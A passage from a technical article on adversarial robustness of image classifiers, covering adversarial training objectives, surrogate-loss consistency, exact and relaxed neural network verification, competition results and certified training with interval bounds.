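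A better reply is that a single bad step does little damage if the trainer attacks the network again before the next one. From the tie, a step along −g₁ raises the maximum to t and makes the second perturbation the worst. The next attack finds that perturbation, and a step along −g₂ lowers the maximum to −t. Another step along −g₂ lowers it to −3t and restores the tie. The three steps together move θ by (0, −3t), which is the direction a combination of the gradients would have given.

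When f is convex in θ, the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ, by a version of Danskin's theorem in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). A subgradient is the slope of a line or plane that touches φ and never lies above it. Steps along negative subgradients can increase φ, but they still approach its minimum, if it has one, when the step sizes shrink suitably. Kolter and Madry write "(sub)gradient" in the notes, which is more careful than the corollary. A deep network's loss is not convex in θ, so even this convergence guarantee doesn't apply.

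The experiments suggest that the flaw is mainly theoretical. Madry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training, and Cevher, who co-wrote the paper with the counterexample, tells students that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

### Raising the loss without causing an error

A second objection is that the adversary maximises the wrong quantity. Trainers want few errors, but an error count changes in whole-number jumps and has no useful gradient, so they minimise a surrogate such as cross-entropy instead. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre, Pappas, Cevher and colleagues (2023) accept the surrogate for the trainer but not for the adversary.

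The surrogate lies above the error count, so lowering it also lowers errors, but raising it need not cause any, because cross-entropy can be higher for a correct but unsure prediction than for a narrow error. This difference can grow with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a correct prediction can have a loss of 6.8, while an error in which the correct class still has a probability of 0.49 has a loss of only 0.71. An adversary who can cause either and maximises cross-entropy will choose the correct prediction over the error, even with a perfect optimiser.

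Robey and colleagues propose giving the two players different objectives. For every wrong class j, the adversary looks for the perturbation that maximises

z_j − z_y

where z_j is the score of class j and z_y is the score of the correct class. The adversary then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If that difference is positive, the network makes an error. If it is not, and the search found the true maximum for every class, no allowed perturbation causes one. The trainer still minimises cross-entropy, but on the perturbation chosen in this way. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the adversary's gain is not the trainer's loss.

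This attack, called BETA (best targeted attack), resembles older attacks based on differences between scores, but its use in training was newer. With two classes it would change nothing, because cross-entropy then depends only on the difference between the two scores, so both objectives have the same maximisers.

Danskin's argument also applies only partly to the new game. Holding δ fixed works because the loss is at a maximum and hardly changes when δ moves. BETA's perturbation maximises the score difference, so cross-entropy may still change when δ moves, and the update ignores how θ affects δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit, ignoring this effect may do little harm, because pixels already at their limits usually stay there after a small change in θ.

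### What changing the adversary's goal achieved

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They tested each network with several attacks, both at its best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and at the end of training. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks. TRADES and MART are other variants of adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, end of training |
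|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA was only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than ten-step PGD under attack, and 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. By the end of training, its lead under attack was 4.7 points, because it showed little robust overfitting, the late loss of robustness common in adversarial training. Someone who saves the best checkpoint therefore gains little from using BETA. BETA also attacks every wrong class, so it takes about nine times as many gradient steps per image as PGD on CIFAR-10, and would need 999 attacks per image on ImageNet.

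When used to test trained networks, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, with only 30 steps and no restarts. Targeted Auto-PGD, which is already part of AutoAttack, did at least as well on all nine with the same number of steps. The objection explains why targeted attacks on score differences work better than attacks on cross-entropy, but testers were already using such targeted attacks.

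The effect of the surrogate loss depends on the network. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to a targeted score difference barely changed the result for the CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues, but it completely broke the defence by Pang and colleagues. Maximising cross-entropy is thus good enough for the usual adversarial training, but it is a very unreliable way to evaluate unfamiliar defences.

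### When a low loss means few errors

A low worst-case cross-entropy loss guarantees a low robust error, so Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so if the average worst-case loss over a set of images is 0.069, the robust error on that set is at most 10%. This bound rises with the average loss and reaches 100% at 0.69, where it guarantees nothing. It is therefore useful for an easy task such as MNIST at ε = 0.1, but much less so for CIFAR-10, where attacks still fool even the most robust networks on more than a quarter of the test images.

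For harder tasks, minimising the worst-case surrogate loss may not minimise the robust error. A surrogate is adversarially consistent if, for any data distribution, driving the worst-case surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the robust error to its minimum. Many common surrogates are consistent in ordinary classification, but *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) found that many surrogates used in practice have no such guarantee under attack. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, determined exactly which surrogates are adversarially consistent for two classes, a much smaller set than in the ordinary case.

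A classifier can have close to the lowest possible worst-case logistic loss and still get every image wrong under attack. For example, suppose all images lie so close together that the adversary can turn any one into any other, and each is equally likely to be labelled +1 or −1. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong half the time, which is the best possible error rate. Another classifier gives some images a score of 0.01 and the rest a score of −0.01. The adversary can always move an image to the wrong side, so this classifier's error is 100%. Yet its worst-case logistic loss is only 0.698, and no classifier can get below 0.693. Making the scores even smaller brings the loss as close to the minimum as desired, while the error stays at 100%.

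The labels in this example are pure noise, unlike those of handwritten digits. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) proves a much better result when the labels remain sufficiently predictable under the best attacks. If the loss also meets mild conditions, the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss. The paper also gives bounds for convex losses such as the logistic loss, but these depend on the data distribution.

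Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, suggest changing the training loop. They prove that, for a broad class of surrogates, some attacks are the strongest possible against every classifier that minimises the worst-case loss. A trainer could therefore keep one set of perturbations and improve it alongside the network, instead of searching for a new attack before each update. Their theorems allow any measurable function as a classifier, so they don't guarantee that this would work for a particular network.

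All these results concern the worst-case loss. PGD gives only a lower bound on it, so the MNIST network's true robust error may be higher than the error measured under any of the attacks.

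## Proving that no attack exists

Verification proves that no perturbation in Δ can change a network's classification of a given image, whereas a failed attack leaves the question open. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show why verification is worth the effort even for a small network. They attacked an MNIST image of an eight with 200 steps of PGD and ten random restarts at ε = 0.1, and the network still classified it correctly. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

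### The smallest gap between two scores

Let z_y be the network's score for the true class and z_j its score for a wrong class j. The network is safe on the image x if

min (z_y(x + δ) − z_j(x + δ)) > 0, over all δ in Δ, for every wrong class j

With ten digits, this means solving nine minimisation problems per image. An attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest gap, but a proof needs a lower limit above zero.

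A made-up network with two pixels and one wrong class shows how the methods differ. The image is x = (0.5, 0.5), ε is 0.1, and the gap between the two scores is

0.3 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Each pixel can range from 0.4 to 0.6, so the pixels differ by at most 0.2. The input of one ReLU is the negative of the other's, so at most one is on at a time. The smallest gap is therefore 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the network is safe. This is easy to see with two ReLUs, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works with thousands.

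### Solving the problem exactly

For a fixed pattern of ReLUs switched on and off, the scores are linear in the pixels, so finding the smallest gap is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, let the solver choose the pattern as well. Their method first computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input z of each ReLU. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on, and if u is at most zero, it is always off. Only the remaining units, which they call unstable, need a binary variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on. The output h of an unstable unit has to satisfy

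h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}

Setting a = 1 forces h to equal z, and setting a = 0 forces h to be zero. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Both ReLUs in the example have inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, so both are unstable and there are four patterns:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Possible values of x₁ − x₂ | Smallest gap |
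|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0.3 |
| on | on | 0 | 0.3 |
| on | off | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| off | on | −0.2 to 0 | 0.1 |

The smallest entry in the last column is the exact answer, 0.1.

Every unstable ReLU doubles the number of patterns. A solver can discard many of them without looking at each, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The total number of ReLUs matters much less than the number of unstable ones, as Tjeng and colleagues found on MNIST networks at ε = 0.1:

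| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Wrong classes ruled out early | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, on a certified bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 s |
| Large convolutional, on a certified bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 s |
| Two hidden layers, on PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |

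The first two networks have the same architecture, but one took almost forty times as long. A network with 546 unstable units has about 10¹⁶⁴ patterns. For a given network, a larger ε widens the range of every unit and makes more units unstable. Depth has a similar effect, because loose limits in one layer lead to looser limits in the next.

Much of the work therefore goes into finding tight values of l and u before the main search begins. Tjeng and colleagues start with a quick estimate for each unit and run a slower linear program only if the estimate leaves the unit unstable. They also tested a cruder encoding that replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|. With this encoding, the mean time per image for the first network in the table rose from 3.5 seconds to over an hour.

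These were large networks for an exact method in 2017. Reluplex, the previous leading exact verifier, could take several hours to find the closest adversarial example for a network with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. The mixed-integer program was 100 to 1,000 times faster on small MNIST networks. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified was a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs. Verification took an average of 15 seconds per image on eight processors, and only 0.31% of the images reached the 20-minute limit.

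The exact answers also show how much PGD misses. For the small convolutional network trained on a certified bound at ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of test images, and the true robust error was 4.38%. For a network of the same design trained and tested at ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22%, and the true robust error was 48.98%. PGD was most likely to miss an image whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the perturbation limit.

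### The triangle around a ReLU

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the mixed-integer program becomes an ordinary linear program. The constraints then allow every pair (z, h) in a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU's own graph runs along the two lower edges, and the upper edge is the line

h = u(z − l) / (u − l)

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) based its method on this relaxation a year before the tutorial. A positive gap for the relaxed network proves that the real one is safe, but the triangle also contains outputs that the ReLU cannot produce. In the example, the upper edge is h = 0.5z + 0.1, so a relaxed unit with an input of 0 may output 0.1, while a ReLU would output 0. A relaxed gap of zero or less therefore doesn't show whether the real network is safe.

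The upper edges for the two ReLUs in the example are 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 and 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1. Their sum is 0.2 because the pixel terms cancel. The gap is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which happens to be the exact minimum.

Even a linear program is slow if it has a variable for every unit and the verifier must solve one for every image and wrong class. Wong and Kolter avoid solving it by using its dual, a second optimisation problem in which every permitted solution, good or bad, gives a valid lower limit on the first. They show that one such solution comes from a single backward pass through a slightly modified network:

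1. Start with the slope of the gap with respect to each output of the last hidden layer.
2. Pass each slope back through its ReLU. Multiply it by 1 if the unit is always on, by 0 if it is always off, and by u/(u − l) if it is unstable.
3. If the unit is unstable and the slope is negative, also account for the constant part of the triangle's upper edge.
4. Multiply by the layer's weights, as in ordinary backpropagation, and repeat until the pixels are reached.

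The pass ends with a linear function vᵀx + d that is never above the gap for any allowed change to the image. As with a linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers this function by ε‖v‖₁, so the lower limit is

vᵀx + d − ε‖v‖₁

In the example, the gap has a slope of −1 on both ReLU outputs. Going back through the ReLUs changes each slope to −0.5, and each upper edge subtracts 0.1 from d. The contributions to the pixels cancel, so v = (0, 0) and d = 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, as before.

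For an unstable unit with a positive slope, the lower limit needs a line below the ReLU instead. Any line h = αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l), which keeps the whole pass linear, but another choice may give a better bound.

The method also needs l and u for every unit, which it finds by running the same calculation layer by layer. This requires a pass for each input pixel and each unstable unit, which Wong and Kolter call the part that scales worst. They considered ImageNet-sized images completely out of reach. Their MNIST network had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, and training it on the bound for 100 passes through the training data took about five hours on one graphics card.

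The bound's usefulness depends heavily on how the network was trained. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 81.68% of test images, and the bound did not prove any image safe. For a network trained using the bound, PGD found errors on 4.11%, and the bound proved that no attack could cause errors on more than 5.82%.

Computing these error rates requires the true labels, which are unknown for new inputs. Wong and Kolter suggest running the same test with the predicted class instead. If the test succeeds, no image within ε gets a different prediction, so the input cannot be a slightly altered version of an image the network would have classified correctly. The test never misses such an attack, but it also raises false alarms on harmless inputs near a decision boundary.

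### Interval bounds

The cheapest method keeps only two numbers per unit, its lowest and highest possible value. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a midpoint μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of the interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as two forward passes.

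In the example, both pixels have a midpoint of 0.5 and a radius of 0.1. The inputs to both ReLUs have a midpoint of 0 and a radius of 0.2, so they lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and the outputs lie between 0 and 0.2. Both ranges are exact. The error comes in the last step, which treats the two outputs as independent even though they depend on the same pixels. It therefore allows both outputs to be 0.2 at once, which gives a lower limit on the gap of 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. Because this limit is negative, it doesn't prove that no attack exists.

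The same loss occurs at every layer after the first, so intervals for deep networks can become far too wide. Gowal and colleagues avoid one such loss by bounding the gap directly from the last hidden layer. Suppose the true class has the score h + 0.1 and the wrong class has the score h, with h between 0 and 0.2. The gap is always 0.1, but separate intervals for the two scores would give a lower bound of −0.1.

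Intervals are still useful inside the slower methods. Tjeng and colleagues use them for a quick first estimate of l and u. For the first layer they use only intervals, which are exact there because the adversary can change each pixel independently.

The triangle does not always match the exact answer either. If the second ReLU's input is x₁ + x₂ − 1 instead of x₂ − x₁, its range is still −0.2 to 0.2, but the upper edges no longer cancel. They add up to x₁ − 0.3, which reaches 0.3 when x₁ = 0.6.

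| Method | Gap with ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Gap with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Triangle | 0.1 | 0 |
| Intervals | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Both networks are safe, but the triangle cannot rule out a tie for the second.

### A limit on relaxations

By 2019 researchers had proposed many relaxations of this kind, some solving the linear program and others its dual. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that most of them belong to one family, in which each nonlinear unit is relaxed separately. For a ReLU, the triangle is the tightest such relaxation. They proved that no method in the family can give a tighter bound than the linear program with a triangle around every unit and the best values of l and u, and that switching to the dual does not improve the bound.

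They then measured how good this best case is. It requires solving linear programs for every unit in the network, so they used a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. All figures are percentages of test images:

| Training | ε | Errors found by PGD | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Best linear program | Wong and Kolter's bound |
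|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On PGD examples | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| On the certified bound | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

The exact solver ran out of time on many images in the first two rows, so the true error there is known only to within a range. For the network trained on PGD examples, the best linear program still overstates the robust error by at least 27 percentage points. It takes far more computation than the quick backward pass but improves on it by only about 10 points, so most of the overstatement comes from the triangle relaxation and not from the shortcut that Wong and Kolter took. The overstatement nearly disappears for the network trained on the bound.

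Salman and colleagues also estimated the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds, using ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, PGD's estimate was 1.5 to 5 times the ε that the linear programs could certify. Part of that difference may arise because PGD missed closer adversarial examples.

The limit applies only to methods that relax each unit separately, given a range for its input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it with a tighter relaxation of a single neuron, and its fast algorithm beat the best result possible with triangles. The leading verifiers now avoid the limit by splitting the problem into cases.

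### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier first tries a relaxation that takes little compute. If that fails, it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. The unit is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a triangle relaxation. The verifier drops any case with a positive lower bound and splits the others again.

This is enough to prove the second network in the example safe. If the first ReLU is off, the lower limit rises from 0 to 0.1, which closes that case. If it is on, the limit is still 0, so the verifier also splits on the second ReLU, and both resulting cases have a limit of 0.1. The proof takes three cases instead of all four patterns, and the reduction can be enormous in large networks.

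Mixed-integer solvers work in a similar way, but they usually solve a linear program for each case. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead uses a fast backward calculation like Wong and Kolter's and runs it on graphics cards. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the verifier tunes by gradient ascent instead of keeping them fixed. The β part, introduced in a paper Kolter co-authored, adds the conditions from the splits to the backward calculation. According to *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024), the team behind the tool had by then won the field's yearly competition four times in a row.

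### What verifiers could handle in 2026

That competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of questions about one or more networks, and a tool has to answer each one with a proof or a counterexample within a time limit.

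α,β-CROWN came first again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. These are some of the winner's results:

| Benchmark | Parameters in largest network | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
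| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each. When researchers first verified them, the problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of under two minutes per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

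A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG16 network is by far the largest in the table, but some of its problems let the adversary change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison and have an ε of just 1/255, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. Transformers contain operations such as softmax that are harder to bound than a ReLU. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, which round their internal values to −1 or 1.

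The safeNLP results show how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found all 662 counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 proofs. A single relaxation left most of the safe cases undecided even though the networks have just 128 ReLUs.

Networks trained to be verifiable can also be hard to verify. For one new benchmark, Kaulen, a co-organiser of the competition, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool ran out of time on 5% of the images overall, and on 14% for the worst network, a wide CIFAR-10 model at ε = 2/255. In the competition, it solved 38 of the 60 problems from these networks, many of which were chosen because they had been slow or had timed out.

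A proof from one of these tools is also only as reliable as the tool's code. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed the images on which PGD found an adversarial example, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. ACT received ten penalties for incorrect answers on other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN received one, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples designed to expose such mistakes, and Vibecheck received none. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output its proofs in a form that others can check.

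## Training a network to have a useful certified bound

Kolter and Madry's adversarially trained MNIST network misclassified 2.83% of the test images under PGD at ε = 0.1, and a better attack could raise that figure. In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, they look for an upper limit on the error with interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest possible value of every unit. The certified error is the share of test images without a proof that the network classifies them correctly under every allowed perturbation. At ε = 0.1, it is 100%. Kolter and Madry got a usable result only with ε below 0.001. At ε = 0.0001 the certified error is 2.61%, but that ε is about a fortieth of one brightness level, too small a change for an ordinary image file to store.

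A certified error of 100% means that the intervals are too wide to rule out attacks, whether or not any exist. The intervals widen with depth because the calculation treats the inputs of each layer as independent. Suppose two units hold the values a and b, both between −0.1 and 0.1. Ignoring ReLUs, one layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those results, recovering a and b. The intervals after the first layer run from −0.2 to 0.2, which is correct. They are the same after the second layer, which is twice the true width, because the calculation allows a + b and a − b to be 0.2 at the same time. Five such pairs of layers would make the intervals 32 times too wide. Kolter and Madry's network has six layers of weights, and they note that the bounds looked better in their third chapter, where the network had three.

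A much stronger verifier may not help. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer convolutional network that classified 98.97% of MNIST images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 0.1. When they ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, it proved none of them safe.

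### Putting the worst case into the loss

Kolter and Madry's remedy is to train on the bound itself. For an image with the correct class y, let m_j be the interval method's lower limit on the gap z_y − z_j between the scores of class y and a wrong class j. Cross-entropy depends only on these gaps:

ℓ = log(1 + Σ e^(−(z_y − z_j))), summed over the wrong classes

Under any allowed perturbation, each gap is at least m_j, so no term in the sum can exceed e^(−m_j). Therefore

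max ℓ(hθ(x + δ), y) ≤ log(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)), over all δ in Δ

The right-hand side is the certified loss. The notebook computes it by passing −m_j to the usual cross-entropy function in place of the scores, with 0 for the correct class.

For example, an image with two wrong classes and gaps of 4 and 3 has a loss of 0.07. An attack lowers the gaps to 2 and 1, which raises the loss to 0.41. If the intervals guarantee only that the gaps are at least 1 and −0.5, the certified loss is 1.10, and the true worst-case loss lies between 0.41 and 1.10. Part of that range comes from wide intervals. The certified loss can also be too high because it combines the smallest gap for every class, and a single perturbation rarely minimises all the gaps.

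Gradient descent can minimise the certified loss without running an attack, either by moving the centres of the intervals further apart or by making the intervals narrower. Since a layer widens intervals in proportion to the absolute values of its weights, training discourages large weights and calculations in which large terms have to cancel, like the one with a + b and a − b.

Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt to this loss surprisingly well. For their MNIST network at ε = 0.1, intervals alone gave a certified error of 2.92%, and an exact solver lowered it only to 2.23%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96%. However, according to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), this adaptation imposes strong regularisation, which grows with the size of the region that the intervals cover. Wider networks improved the results in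 that study, but deeper ones did not.

The method is also fast. Gowal and colleagues found that, for a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD. A faster version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes.

### Raising ε slowly

Kolter and Madry warn against starting training at the full ε of 0.1, because the network then collapses to giving all ten digits the same probability and never recovers. They do not explain why, but the intervals are probably so wide at first that the quickest way to lower the loss is to shrink the weights until the image hardly affects the scores. All the gaps and interval widths are then close to zero, and the loss is log 10, or about 2.3. With tiny weights in several layers, changing any one layer barely alters the output, so the gradient is too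 small for training to recover.

Their run therefore raises ε in stages over 25 passes through the training data. The certified error in the last column is always for ε = 0.1:

| After pass | ε in training | Training loss | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 3.38% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2.29% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1.72 | 16.22% | 82.85% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 5.71% | 16.92% |
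| 11 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 6.84% | 12.99% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 5.15% | 9.67% |

The first pass is ordinary training. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the loss by 13 and visibly raises the clean error, but the network recovers. After the tenth pass, the bound proves 83% of the test images safe at ε = 0.1, although the network has not yet trained at that limit.

Kolter and Madry say they picked the schedule "rather randomly". They also kept the learning rate at 0.1 throughout, which may be why the results still fluctuated late in the run. The certified error rose from 10.70% after pass 19 to 11.63% after pass 20.

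Gowal and colleagues raised ε more smoothly and blended in the ordinary loss:

κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss)

They started with κ = 1 and lowered it to 1/2 during training. They also found that training with a larger ε than they used in testing often gave better networks. Their recipe needed hundreds of passes to raise ε, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recount in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Later researchers shortened this phase with better starting weights and extra regularisation.

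### What the final errors establish

The finished network has a clean error of 5.15%, which does not measure its robustness to attacks. Its error of 7.79% under 40-step PGD is a lower bound on the robust error at ε = 0.1, and its certified error of 9.67% is an upper bound. The difference is 188 of the 10,000 test images, whose robustness is undecided.

As in the notes' other experiments, both calculations allow pixel values outside the valid range, so the robust error on real images could be slightly below 7.79%. The certified bound still holds, because a proof for the larger set of perturbations also covers the valid ones.

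The 9.67% also applies only to these test images. For a new image, whose true label is unknown, a proof does not show that the prediction is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) points out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, it remains so throughout the certified region.

At ε = 0.1, the notes' two robust networks compare as follows:

| | Adversarial training | Certified training |
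|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.85% | 5.15% |
| Error under 40-step PGD | 2.86% | 7.79% |
| Certified error, by intervals | 100% | 9.67% |

The network with the guarantee makes more mistakes on clean images than the other network does under attack. A user who cares only about the worst case would have reason to prefer it only if some undiscovered attack could raise the other network's error from 2.86% to well above 7%. That seems unlikely, given how little outside attackers achieved against a similar network in the public MNIST contest. The comparison is slightly uneven. The certified network shrinks the image one layer earlier, so it has 28,324 hidden units instead of 47,140, and it trained for 25 passes over the data instead of ten.

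Most of its disadvantage came from the rough settings. Using the same kind of bound at the same ε, Gowal and colleagues reached a clean error of 1.06%, a PGD error of 2.11% and a certified error of 2.23%. This proven maximum is lower than the PGD error of the notes' adversarially trained network. Their own adversarially trained network had lower clean and PGD errors, 0.59% and 1.34%, but they could not obtain a useful certified bound for it.

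### Certified training before the tutorial

In 2017, Wong and Kolter trained on a certified loss using the triangle relaxation and reached a certified error of 5.82% on MNIST at ε = 0.1. In 2018, Mirman and colleagues used methods from program analysis to enclose the possible values of each layer in geometric shapes, including boxes (equivalent to intervals) and zonotopes, which also represent how the values depend on one another. Both groups' results suggested that good guarantees required tighter bounds than intervals provide.

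Gowal and colleagues showed otherwise later that year. They differed from Mirman and colleagues in using cross-entropy, bounding the score gaps directly from the last hidden layer and raising ε gradually. The table compares their certified errors with those that Wong and colleagues had published for single networks in a follow-up to the 2017 paper:

| Dataset and ε | Wong and colleagues | Gowal and colleagues |
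|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 43.10% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

The second row exaggerates the difference, because Gowal and colleagues got 26.92% when they trained a network with the older method themselves. Even so, intervals did better in every comparison except at the smaller limit on CIFAR-10. They also needed little enough computation to be used on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The certified error on those pictures was 93.87% at ε = 1/255, which is poor but better than the 99.9% error of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

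### Why looser bounds train better networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five bounds under the same conditions. To measure tightness, they took one ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted the share of images each method could certify as ε grew, and calculated the area under the curve. They then trained a new network with each bound and tested it at ε = 0.3:

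| Bound | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with intervals for the inner layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox method uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs and keeps exact formulas for the rest, so on any network it can certify every image that intervals can. The best possible network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best one for intervals, and Jovanović and colleagues prove this for any two bounds related in this way. However, gradient descent does not find the better network, even though it exists.

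They blame two properties of the loss. One is that some bounds jump as the parameters change. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with either the line h = 0 or the line h = z, depending on whether the range of its input z extends further below zero or above it. Suppose the input is x + w, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a parameter. As w rises past 0, CROWN switches from h = 0 to h = z, and the lower bound drops from 0 to about −1. The slope on either side of w = 0 doesn't reflect this drop. The hBox bound also jumps at points where a ReLU becomes stable.

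The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the first layer's weights. With intervals, the bound is piecewise linear. Wong and Kolter's method multiplies by u/(u − l) at every unstable ReLU, where l and u are the limits on its input, and these fractions compound from layer to layer. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a bound can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

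Only intervals avoid both problems, which fits the ranking but doesn't prove the explanation. A further experiment is more convincing. Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval by 1 at both ends before each ReLU, and the trained networks certified 80.0% of the images on average. They then made versions that were always tighter than this but had jumps. The average rose to 81.8% with few jumps but fell to 57.0% with very many. Tightness therefore helps when the loss remains easy to minimise. They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but removing one flaw usually made another worse, and none of their variants beat plain intervals.

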